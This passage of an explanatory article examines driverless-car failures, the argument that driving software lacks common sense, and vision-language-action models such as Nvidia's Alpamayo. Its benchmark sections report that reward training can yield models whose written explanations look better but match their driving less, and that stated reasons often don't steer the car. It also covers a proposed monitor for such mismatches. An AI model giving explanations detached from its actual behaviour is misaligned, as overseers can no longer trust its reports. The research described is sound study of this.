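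Rare events are also hard to learn from when they are mixed with ordinary ones. Training adjusts a network by averaging the changes calculated from many examples. Liu and Feng show that if only one example in a million is relevant to safety, random variation in the others can hide its effect. Selecting the dangerous examples helps, but Liu and Feng argue that engineers must include near misses as well as crashes, so the network also learns from what went right.

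Careful selection can reduce the amount of data needed to train a driving system. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided their data into groups, measured how much each group improved a planner's driving score, and kept adding data from whichever group helped most. Their method beat other selection methods while using up to 80% less data. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* describes a commercial tool with a similar aim, which searches data from more than 8 million cars for failures worth training on. But no selection method can find a situation that the fleet has never recorded.

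Simulation can fill some of these gaps. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) reports that Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes and randomly varied their details to create new tests. Engineers can also use importance sampling, which makes a rare danger common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If a hazard that normally occurs once in a million miles appears every 100 simulated miles, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. Engineers can then estimate a tiny risk from a manageable number of runs, though Liu and Feng warn that the method can become unreliable in scenes with many variables.

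Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Dashcam videos partly answer this objection because they contain scenes that no engineer invented, from cities where no driverless fleet operates. In the *Dash2Sim* experiment, the researchers also trained the weakest planner on their simulated roadworks. Training on data from one city improved its results across all 17 cities, and data from ten gave most of the available benefit. With data from all 17, its score rose only from about 18 to about 24. The videos came from daytime drives in good weather, and nobody yet knows how well scores in this simulator predict driving on real roads.

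Generative AI can produce more scenes by recombining what it has learned. Koopman expects this to help with some unusual combinations but not to be enough, because the generator's own training data has gaps. For instance, a generated flood could look convincing but misrepresent how a car behaves in deep water.

The best evidence in the developers' favour is Waymo's injury record. If the company's estimate of 82% fewer injury crashes is even roughly right, a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on the streets it serves without having met every kind of unusual situation. Koopman accepts that nobody needs to catch every edge case, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. He thinks an acceptable level is easily a decade away, if companies can reach it at all. Expansion makes this harder, because a fleet that drives ten times as far meets ten times as many surprises unless the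 number per mile falls.

Olson doubts that collecting cases will ever be enough, because cars keep encountering new ones. He compares the approach to Pokémon, in which players try to catch every creature. He argues that a 16-year-old who has just passed a driving course has seen very little of the road but can work out what to do in a situation they haven't been shown.

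## The argument that these failures show a lack of common sense

Olson's 16-year-old has driven for only a few dozen hours, yet would probably cope with most of the situations that driverless cars have mishandled. Several researchers attribute this to the teenager's common sense, which they say the software lacks. If they are right, many of the failures share one cause, and companies will keep encountering new failures of the same kind however much driving they record. Otherwise, the failures are ordinary faults in sensors, priorities, memory and training data, which engineers can repair one by one.

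### What common sense would consist of in driving

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives everyday examples in an essay The Next Web republished as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). A driver will drive over a paper bag in the road but steer round broken glass, and will stop for a dog but carry on towards a flock of pigeons, because pigeons fly away. In each case, the right response depends on what the driver knows about that kind of object.

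Mitchell defines common sense as broad knowledge about the world and the ability to adapt it to new circumstances. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) adds that commonsense reasoning is provisional, in that people draw a conclusion from the information they have and revise it when they get more. A driver who sees brake lights ahead assumes there is a queue, then changes her mind when a deer walks out from between the cars.

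Driving draws on at least five kinds of everyday knowledge. For each, the table lists a rule of thumb that people use and a failure that seems to show the system lacks that knowledge.

| Everyday knowledge | Rule of thumb | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| How objects and water behave | Don't drive into water if you can't tell how deep it is | The flooded road in San Antonio |
| Things persist when hidden | If an officer told you to stop, keep waiting when a van blocks your view | The Waymo that moved off and crashed |
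| What people and signals intend | Treat a row of cones as a wall, even if your car fits through the gaps | The closed freeway lanes |
| Which rule gives way to which | Stay put for a school bus, even if you seem to be in its way | The Waymos that drove on past the flashing lights |
| When you don't understand | If you can't see, slow down | The Tesla crashes in glare and dust |

These rules work because drivers can follow them with very little information. Drivers can't see how deep brown water is, but they don't need to know. In the earlier flood calculation, following the rule means setting *d*, the probability that the water is too deep, to 1 whenever the driver can't judge the depth.

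An engineer could easily write that rule into software, but it is hard to tell when the rule applies, and a car that stopped at every puddle would be useless in the rain. People judge when to stop from the width of the water, the dip in the road or a half-covered fence post, often without being able to say how. Mitchell argues that much of this core knowledge is unwritten and unconscious, which makes it very hard to catalogue for a computer.

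Rules of thumb also conflict. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) describes a program that infers the state of the road from the behaviour of nearby vehicles, much as a driver who sees three cars swerve at the same spot assumes there is something in the lane. This is usually a good rule, but when the car in front drives into a flood, following its example conflicts with the rule of staying out of floodwater.

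Some of this knowledge appears very early. According to Mitchell's essay, by the age of two to five months babies expect hidden objects to go on existing. This makes the crash involving the police officer look especially odd, although the driver's task there is harder than the baby's. A driver has to know that the officer still exists and that the officer's order still applies, which takes some knowledge of what police are for.

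### Who makes the argument

Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who has advised NHTSA on safety, set out one of the fullest versions of this argument for driving. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensory information, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what is missing. When snow covers part of a lane marking, for example, people infer the rest from the part they can see. Cummings argues that machine learning can't make that kind of inference.

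She divides driving into four levels, each with more uncertainty than the last. The first is skill, such as keeping the car in its lane, and the second is following rules, such as stopping at a stop sign. The third is knowledge, which lets a driver recognise a stop sign half covered by leaves, and the fourth is expertise, which a driver needs at a junction where several signs contradict each other. In her account, software does well only at the lower levels. One of her examples is a 2017 collision in Las Vegas between a driverless shuttle and a lorry. The lorry was backing slowly towards the shuttle, and the lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a person would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and couldn't reverse.

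By late 2024, her emphasis had moved to perception. She said on the podcast The Deep View that most of the problems arose because the cars struggled to form a correct picture of the world. She singled out the rotating lights on emergency vehicles, which confuse computer vision in ways researchers don't know how to fix, and false detections, which she blamed for much of the cars' hard braking. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she urges designers to learn from aviation, where she saw accidents happen because pilots and computers misread each other.

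The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a simpler version of the case since 2016. He argues that a person who knows little about parades can still see a crowd and decide to stop and wait, whereas software that has only memorised examples may fail to match the crowd to what it has stored about individual people. Marcus repeated the argument in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* in August 2023, days after California let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. He granted that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but pointed to a driverless car that had just got stuck in wet concrete. He wrote that safety still depended too much on "the vagaries of data" and too little on reasoning.

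Marcus has often worked with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who specialises in common sense in machines. Their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*, argues that trustworthy AI needs common-sense knowledge. Davis has also warned, in a remark quoted in Mitchell's essay, that the public easily assumes a program that passes a test has the intelligence of a person who passes it.

Mitchell has become more cautious about the conclusion. In her essay, she predicted that a lack of common sense would probably be the main obstacle to the wide use of driverless cars. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Mitchell (2023) still held that AI systems seemed to lack rich internal models of the world, but called it an open question whether current methods would give these systems the understanding they need. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (July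 2026), she said that she "never would've dreamed" of how far training on human language and images had taken AI, and doubted that "real understanding" is a single thing.

Igal Raichelgauz, who runs the driving-technology company Autobrains, makes this argument bluntly in *Autonomous cars need common sense*. He cites Waymo's 2026 recalls over floods and roadworks and writes that driverless cars "fail in ways that no human would". People do drive into floods, and he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his claim is clear enough to test.

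Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The situation is easy for almost any driver.
2. The sensors delivered the information that was needed.
3. What failed was the software's understanding of the scene.
4. More data and more patches will not supply that understanding.

The argument's conclusion is that the systems lack common sense and that this limits where they can safely drive. An incident supports the argument only if it satisfies the first three premises. The fourth premise is a forecast, so no single incident can show whether it is true.

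### Are the situations easy?

Most of these failures are ones that a person would easily avoid. Almost any sober, attentive driver would have stayed out of the coned-off lanes, waited for the hidden officer, and, after hitting a pedestrian, got out to check. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enters the real world*, calls the spring roadworks failures "a ridiculous engineering failure" because roadworks are a normal part of highway driving.

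Other cases fit the argument less well. Exponent thought a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman thrown into the Cruise robotaxi's path, so only what the car did afterwards satisfies the premise. The police traffic break on Interstate 280 might confuse a newcomer to California, though few newcomers would try to overtake on the hard shoulder.

Floods are the most awkward example, because people also drive into them and drown. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell distinguishes competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do. A driver who enters a flood because he is late for work may know the rule, so he has the competence but fails in performance. But some drivers don't know how dangerous shallow moving water can be. The situation isn't easy for them, so the premise must be narrowed to "easy for a driver who knows the rule".

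### Did the sensors deliver?

The glare and dust crashes count against this premise, because Tesla's software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo made the general point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." Waymo has an interest in saying so, since its cars carry lidar and radar and Tesla's rely on cameras. Waymo's collisions with thin chains and gates before 2025 also count against the premise.

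Yet the poor-visibility crashes may support the argument in another way. A person blinded by the sun knows it and slows down. Cummings argued on The Deep View that degraded information can be worse than none, because the system may carry on as if its sensors were working normally. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reports on a workshop whose participants listed this kind of self-knowledge, called metacognition, among the signs of understanding. Metacognition lets a person or animal recognise that it needs more information. On that view, the system's failure to slow down suggests a lack of understanding, even if glare explains why it missed the lorry.

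In several of the best-documented cases, the car had roughly the information a person would have had, as the argument requires. Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, and Waymo's software had detected the school buses. The San Antonio Waymo detected the water, and although its sensors may not have shown the depth, a driver wouldn't have seen it either.

Cummings's idea of top-down reasoning makes the premise harder to apply. Suppose a camera records a red corner and the letters "ST" sticking out of a hedge. A person could recognise the stop sign from that image, but the software doesn't detect it. An engineer would log this as a perception failure. Cummings could answer that people perceive the sign because they understand roads, so failing to see it is a failure of understanding. If so, her later view that most problems lie in perception doesn't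 weaken the argument. But the second and third premises are then no longer independent, and nearly any missed object could count as evidence for the conclusion.

Some driving models now write out their reasoning along with a path, which lets researchers study errors in describing the scene separately from errors in reasoning about it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) assessed 150 of these explanations and found 100 reliable. Of the other 50, 43 had a grounding failure, meaning they didn't match the scene, seven recommended something unsafe, and six were illogical (six explanations failed in two ways). The models usually went wrong by misdescribing the road, and seldom by reasoning badly from a correct description. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these proportions may not hold in ordinary driving, and a model's written reasons may not be what determined its path.

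Mitchell's 2023 article describes the clearest example of good sensing and poor understanding. A Tesla kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason, until its owner noticed a roadside billboard with a picture of a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car had correctly detected a stop sign but had not recognised that it was part of an advertisement. However, the evidence is one Twitter post by the owner, without any logs from the car.

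### Understanding or ordinary error?

The third premise is the hardest to defend. When a lift stops at the wrong floor because a technician entered the wrong number, nobody says that the lift lacks common sense. Some of the failures look similar, including the courtesy rule that misfired beside school buses, the low penalty for hitting a utility pole, and Uber's tracking rule, which discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

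The flood case may belong with these. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo describes the car as "detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The software therefore had a category for water that a car might not be able to cross, which is a small piece of everyday knowledge, and the car slowed but did not stop. If changing one number in the software would have made it stop, the failure is better described as a badly chosen setting than as a lack of common sense.

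Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that people also learn bad rules, but usually notice when a rule is about to produce something absurd. A school caretaker told to keep the drive clear for buses wouldn't push through a line of children to do it. On this reading, the software lacked a general check that could catch an absurd result, whichever rule had produced it. This version of the premise is more demanding, and finding an ordinary bug does not refute it.

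Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a check of this sort, a separate onboard system that examines every path the main software proposes and is meant to block those that break physical limits or traffic law. Waymo published this in August 2026. By November 9 its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes another 11 times, so the check evidently didn't stop them. The check may have relied on the same mistaken picture of the road as the main software, in which the lane was open and there was nothing to block.

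The Cruise dragging is probably the best single case for the premise, because the software failed to make an everyday inference about where the woman was. Even in that case, a simple rule to stay still would have prevented the dragging.

The crash involving the hidden officer may or may not show a lack of common sense. A longer memory might be enough to fix the fault. But if the software had no way to connect an officer it couldn't see with an order that still applied, the fault is closer to what Marcus and Mitchell describe.

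A dozen ordinary bugs might still have a common cause. Each may have caused trouble only because the software had no general knowledge to fall back on when a specific rule failed. That would explain the pattern, but so might the fact that any large program has bugs and journalists report the ones that produce strange manoeuvres.

### Will data and patches supply it?

Cummings called the practice of collecting more examples after each failure "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". The computer scientist Hector Levesque described a similar habit in Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). Engineers start with the most common cases, refine the system to handle more of them, and stop when it handles, for instance, 99.9% of cases. If the remaining 0.1% consists of situations unlike one another, further refinement will help little.

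Software fixes have had mixed results. Waymos kept entering closed freeway lanes after the June 2026 update and kept passing school buses after the 2025 update, as the premise predicts. But Uber's revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian in a replay and would have braked in time. Reports of phantom braking fell after Tesla's updates, though other factors may have contributed. None of these results shows whether the software gained general knowledge or only a better response to one kind of scene.

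The critics' forecasts also test their argument. In 2021 Cummings placed driverless cars at level six on NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity, meaning a prototype not yet proven in realistic conditions. She wrote that AI shouldn't run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, much further than her article suggested it could. Her forecast about freeways was more accurate. In late 2024 she said that driverless freeway travel would be the real test of the technology and that she didn't expect Waymo to succeed at it. Two years later, California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. However, her main worry was the violence of high-speed crashes, and the entries into closed lanes hurt nobody.

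Waymo's engineers draw the opposite lesson from their experience. The company has moved from many small specialised programs to a few large models, which use data "rather than brittle human priors" to determine what matters in a scene. These priors are assumptions that engineers build in by hand. Uber's assumption that an unidentified object stays still was one, so the Tempe crash supports Waymo's point.

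Mitchell's 2023 article describes an experiment that suggests training on data can, on a small scale, produce knowledge that nobody put in. Researchers generated 20 million sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello and trained a neural network to predict the next move. They never gave it the rules or any indication that the sequences came from a game. They then trained simpler networks, called probes, to read its internal activity, and the probes could identify which squares held black or white pieces. The researchers also showed, by altering that activity, that the network was using its model of the board to predict moves.

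Mitchell calls this a fascinating proof of principle, but sees a wide gap between such a simple world and the real one. Her surprise at more recent models suggests that the gap has narrowed. The fourth premise now looks doubtful as a claim about what data can ever achieve. It is better supported as a description of what patches to particular driving systems have achieved so far.

### Does it matter how the car knows?

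Even if all four premises were true, someone could ask why the conclusion matters, given how badly people drive. People who have excellent common sense when sober may still drive drunk. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* discusses a newspaper article by a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical trial. Doctors stop a trial early when the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in one year, and the surgeon sees a duty to expand the use of driverless cars quickly.

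A car that avoids a pedestrian keeps her just as safe whether or not it understands what a pedestrian is. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Cummings told The Deep View that she wants cars "slightly better than your average human driver", and that a fair comparison would need about 250 million miles of commercial driving. Waymo's driverless mileage has since passed that figure, with far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

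This objection is strong for someone choosing a ride across Phoenix tomorrow, but weaker for a regulator deciding where the cars may go next, because a good record holds only for conditions like those that produced it. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell describes an AI system that scored well on questions about scientific diagrams, and still did well without being shown the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Its score would have been a poor guide to how it would handle a diagram with no such clues. Similarly, a car that has learned to stay out of closed lanes from some local habit of Phoenix road crews could have a perfect record there and fail in Denver.

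People's mistakes are also easier to plan for. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, observes that robotaxis avoid common human errors such as speeding but make "weirder mistakes". Rumble strips wake drowsy drivers, and road crews park heavy lorries behind their workers to protect them from inattentive ones. People have had a century to develop such measures, but far less time to prepare for cars that drive neatly between the cones. Cummings, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, warns regulators that "AI failure modes will not follow a predictable path". So a lack of common sense could matter even if the cars crash less often, because the remaining crashes would be harder for other people to prevent.

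### A label or an explanation?

A more damaging objection is that saying a car "lacks common sense" only renames its mistake without explaining it. The phrase fits a car that brakes for a shadow and also one that fails to brake for a lorry. If it fits every possible mistake, it can't help anyone predict which ones a car will make.

Mitchell's work gives this objection some support. Her 2020 article borrows AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "understanding" that people pack with many different meanings. One participant in her workshop argued that anyone who thinks understanding is a single general process has to show that it is one in people. In her essay in The Next Web, Mitchell also writes that "common sense" seems to capture "exactly what current AI cannot do". If that were a definition, the argument's conclusion would be true whatever the cars did, because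 any ability AI gained would no longer count as common sense.

Vague terms can still be useful. Mitchell points out that biologists made progress with "gene" long before they settled what a gene was. Researchers can make "common sense" useful by breaking it into parts, like the five in the table, and using each part to predict failures. For example, someone who thinks a car can't reason about things hidden from view should be able to name ten scenes it will get wrong, including some that look nothing like a police officer behind a van.

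### Telling the explanations apart

The rival explanations predict different results if engineers change one thing in a simulator and run the scene again.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor limits | Give the software the true type and position of everything in view | The failure disappears |
| Badly set priorities | Change one cost or rule | The failure disappears in every version of the scene |
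| Short memory | Vary how long the officer stays hidden | The car waits through short gaps and moves off after longer ones |
| Thin training data | Add more examples of the scene | Failures become steadily rarer, mainly in scenes like those added |
| Lack of common sense | Try unfamiliar scenes that depend on the same everyday fact | The car fails in many of them, even with perfect sensor data and after engineers have fixed the original scene |

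Engineers could test the flooded-road case by setting the planner's input to show, with certainty, that the water is too deep. If the car then stops, the fault was in its depth estimate, but if it still drives in, the fault is in its priorities.

The experiment with simulated roadworks came close to the first test in the table. The planners received the positions of all the recorded cones and signs and still drove badly, so sensor limits can't fully explain their failures. Adding examples from 17 cities helped the weakest planner only a little. That could mean it needed far more data, or that it was learning layouts without learning what cones are for.

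To tell those two possibilities apart, engineers would have to test whether a repair also works in new scenes. Suppose they write 20 versions of the hidden-officer scene. In some, a bus blocks the view, and in others the officer steps behind a patrol car or hands over to a colleague. They train the software on five versions and test it on the other 15. If the car handles the five but fails most of the rest, it has learned particular scenes. If it handles nearly all of them, and also waits when a lorry hides a road worker's stop sign, it has learned something general about orders and hidden people, and whether to call that common sense would matter little in practice.

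Raichelgauz proposes looking for such knowledge in routine driving instead of waiting for failures, for example by asking whether a car recognises that a parked truck may hide pedestrians. Routine driving would provide evidence every day, but the test needs a control, because the car might have learned to slow down for all trucks. Engineers could replace the truck in the simulator with a low flatbed trailer that nobody could hide behind. If the car slows only for the truck, it is responding to what the truck might hide.

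## Attempts to supply the missing judgement: reasoning models, written rules and human helpers

Engineers can try to add the everyday knowledge that driving software may lack. Some train models to produce a reason in words before choosing a path, hoping that a model trained on large amounts of text already contains knowledge missing from driving data. Others write the knowledge down as rules. Robotaxi companies also rely on people, who respond to queries from the cars and decide which roads the cars should avoid.

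### From a scene to a reason to a path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about them and outputs a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models are among the best documented. *Alpamayo-R1* describes the steps:

1. A vision encoder converts the camera images into numerical codes, and the system adds the car's recent movement.
2. A language model processes the codes and generates a short reason, for example that the car should move right to clear some construction barriers.
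3. A second network uses the images, the movement and the reason to produce a path for the next six seconds or so, with an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second.

Recordings of driving don't include the reasons for the driver's decisions, so Nvidia added them to 700,000 video clips. Human annotators and AI models labelled each decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lane, and named only causes that were visible before the decision. Earlier datasets often contained vague advice to be cautious, which didn't specify what the car should do.

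Nvidia then trained the model further by rewarding good answers. When it rewarded only the quality of the reasons, their average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the path fell from 62% to 53%. A model trained this way can learn to give better explanations that have less to do with how it drives. Adding a reward for matching the path raised the share to 85%.

In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model that produced reasons as well as paths left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. When Nvidia counted only near-collisions that were the car's fault, the car drove almost the same average distance between them with reasons (0.87 km) as without (0.86 km). The reasons seem to have helped the car stay on the road, but there is little sign that they prevented collisions.

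Generating reasons also takes time. Nvidia measured 99 milliseconds to get from images to a path with a reason, compared with 29 without one. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 704 milliseconds for the Alpamayo 1 model, probably on a different set-up, and cut this to 155 by speeding up each stage. At 65 mph, a car travels about three metres in 99 milliseconds and 20 metres in 704.

### Scores on rare scenes

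The long-tail dataset that Xu and colleagues collected at Waymo has become a common test for these models. Its 4,021 clips include flooded roads, closed routes and people in uniform directing traffic, all of which Waymo's taxis have mishandled.

For each scene, trained raters mark three possible paths from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and usually take off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns the same mark as a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Further away, the mark falls:

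*score* = *s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1)

where *s* is the raters' mark and *r* is the model's deviation divided by the allowed deviation. At 25 mph or more, the allowed sideways deviation after three seconds is one metre, so a path 1.2 metres from one marked 10 gets 6.3. The final score combines checks at three and five seconds, and is never lower than 4.

In May 2026, *DriveMA* reported a score of 8.079 with a model trained to make its stated actions match its path. In October, Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reported 8.135, the highest published score, with a modified version of Alpamayo 1.5.

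| System | Generates language | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| RAP | No | 8.043 |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as modified by Seo and Joa | Yes | 8.135 |

The best system that generates language leads the best one without it by less than a tenth of a point. The average can also hide serious mistakes, because a model that matched a perfect path in two thirds of the scenes and missed every rated path in the rest would still score 8. The model never drives during the test, so the results can't show whether the car would recover from a poor first choice.

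Waymo has published its own model, EMMA, which handles planning, object detection and road layout as language tasks. Xu and colleagues tested a simplified version built on Google's Gemini. Training it on the rare scenes, giving it more cameras and sampling several answers raised its score on an internal test from 7.14 to 7.39. But this version was built without Waymo's internal driving data and generated no reasons, so its scores are weak evidence of how the taxis behave.

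Seo and Joa's modification controls how strongly the reason affects the path. At each step of generating a path, the system calculates one adjustment with the reason and one without it, and a small network sets the weight given to the difference. They also tested the modification in 300 simulated scenes in which the model drove for ten seconds.

| Use of the reason | Scenes passed | Collisions at fault |
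|---|---|---|
| Removed | 243 | 21 |
| Original strength | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

They ran each scene only once per setting, so chance could account for part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that the reasons contain useful information and that the original model sometimes follows bad ones too closely. In one scene, the reason called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the original model steered off course to follow it.

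### Calling for a stop and driving on

A model can also generate the right reason and then fail to act on it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) added a pedestrian or a stationary car to real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. They changed only the pixels of the added object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path had to come from the object.

All six models the researchers tested reacted weakly. When they added a pedestrian, the text from Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, usually changed to an instruction to slow or stop and mentioned the pedestrian, but most of the planned paths still hit the person. The best result for any model came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, and 62% of its paths were still unsafe.

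That test scored one plan per scene, but a real car would replan as it got closer. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allowed for replanning by having Alpamayo 1.5 drive through simulated reconstructions of real roads while a car ahead stopped. In 24 scenes where it had to brake to avoid a collision, the model slowed down a little but still hit the stopped car in 13.

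The researchers then looked for the cause. In another simulator, a simple program could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether there was an obstacle ahead, so the model was detecting obstacles. When the researchers also turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasons calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the model's planned travel distance changed by only 41 centimetres.

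The planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. In scenes that Nvidia had labelled as unusual, removing the record of the car's recent movement changed the plan's forward motion about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. Relying on recent speed works well in ordinary driving, because a car's speed rarely changes much from one moment to the next. Human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed, so the training data contain few examples of the braking required.

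This is a clear example of a model detecting a hazard and driving on, and outsiders can examine the model. It complicates the argument about common sense because the model's written output often contained the right everyday judgement. More knowledge about pedestrians would not have helped if the path depended mostly on the car's previous speed.

The fault may also be easier to repair than the argument implies. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained another model, ReCogDrive, on edited scenes that required hard braking. They tested it on unedited images of stationary vehicles, with the speed reading changed so that the car appeared to be approaching them. The share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The model also braked more for animals, which were not in the extra training.

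The researchers had retrained only the part that generates the path, so the rest of the model probably already detected that the way was blocked. This is some evidence that patches can produce general improvements, though nearly half the paths in the real images were still unsafe.

### Do the words steer the car?

If a driving model's written reasons don't affect the car's path, they are a poor guide to why the car did something. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasons while leaving the images unchanged. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons moved its path only 14% to 19% as much as blanking its cameras did.

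They also checked whether the path ended on the side given in the reason. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. AutoVLA, a rival research model, matched in 187 of 202. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose reasons often describe a brief nudge around an obstacle. A car that moves left and then returns to the middle of its lane has done what the reason described, but the test misses this because it looks only at where the path ends.

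AutoVLA's high score doesn't prove that its stated reasons control its driving either. Deleting those reasons changed the path more than reversing their meaning did. The reasons and the path may agree because both come from the same images.

Other researchers disagree about how much Alpamayo 1.5's reasons affect its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) calls them "ornamental", because contradictory instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate produced nearly identical paths whenever the model had images or a record of its recent movement. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), however, a made-up reason about a car ahead left the model 20 metres short of its normal position after six seconds. That test took place on an empty simulated road unlike those in the model's training. Words may have more influence when the images give the model little to respond to.

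On another empty road in the simulator, the same model tended to get stuck while generating reasons that mentioned nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced those reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time. The behaviour resembles phantom braking, except that the model also produced written reasons for it.

A model may also fill in details when its images are damaged or missing. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a test with 19,200 images, 20,498 questions and 17 conditions, including clean images, damaged images and no images at all. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the main finding as that models could still give plausible answers without clear images, by drawing on the wording of the question or on general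 knowledge.

This would be dangerous in glare or dust, because a model that describes a typical road gives the planner no reason to slow down.

*Drive the Thoughts* proposes a monitor that compares the system's stated reason with the car's path during driving. It could raise an alarm when the stated reason calls for a stop but the path continues. To catch an invented speed bump, it would need a separate check against the images, because the stated reason and the path would agree.

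### Where general models still slip

Driving models often build on general-purpose models, whose weaknesses could carry over. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models in a test of visual judgement. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, and errors in abstract reasoning only 5%.

The large share of errors that come from perception is a problem for any plan to make cars safer through longer reasoning. If the model has misidentified which lane the cones close, more reasoning may only build on the mistake.

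Another 41% of the failures came from mistakes in inferring things that the image didn't show directly, a skill closer to what critics mean by common sense. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so using a second model to check the first may catch fewer mistakes than engineers hope.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four general models control a real Toyota Corolla on a course of cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway. Specialised driving software does far better, so the result mainly shows that broad knowledge doesn't translate directly into driving skill.

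General models could still help with hazards that a car detects but misjudges, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. They are less promising for hazards that cameras barely capture.

### Written rules and a cyclist behind a van

Engineers can also use a detected hazard to adjust the path directly. Cercola and colleagues did this without retraining Alpamayo 1.5, by adding a penalty that pushed the path away from the obstacle as the model generated it. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking fell from 13 to none.

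A real car has to estimate the obstacle's position. In simulated scenes at new sites, 65% of the original model's paths hit the obstacle. The penalty cut this to 6% with the exact position and to 11.7% with a position estimated from the model's own internal activity. The model therefore had most of the information it needed to stop, and a simple written rule made use of it.

Logic programs can also keep track of objects that the sensors no longer detect. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, combined learned object detection with answer set programming, a method that finds sets of facts consistent with written rules. Their program uses abduction, or looking for the best explanation of an observation. According to *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), the program receives at each moment the detected objects, predictions of where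 known objects should be, and the likelihood that the two match.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 mph when a cyclist on a side road, riding towards its lane at 4 metres a second, passes behind a parked van six metres long. The car is 30 metres from the point where their paths will cross. A program of this kind could handle the scene as follows:

1. The detector stops reporting the cyclist.
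2. The program compares explanations. She may be behind the van, she may have left the camera's view, or the detector may have missed her. Because she was moving towards the van and disappeared at its edge, the rules favour the first explanation.
3. The program keeps her in its records, assumes that she is still riding at the same speed, and predicts that she will reappear in 1.5 seconds.
4. The planner treats the crossing point as a hazard and brakes.

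If the software stops tracking the cyclist instead, it detects her again when the car is only ten metres from the crossing point. Even if the car starts braking hard 0.3 seconds later, it hits her at about 22 mph. If the software had kept tracking her, the car could have stopped in time with about half that braking force.

A formal safety rule could protect her even if the sensors had never detected her. In 2017 Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas based on driving principles such as taking care where visibility is limited. A simplified rule for a hidden corner is

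*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*) ≤ *d*

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking rate and *d* the distance to the nearest point where someone could emerge. With the same hard braking and reaction time, the car could travel at no more than 22 mph when it was ten metres from the van's corner, and at less than 15 mph when it was five metres away.

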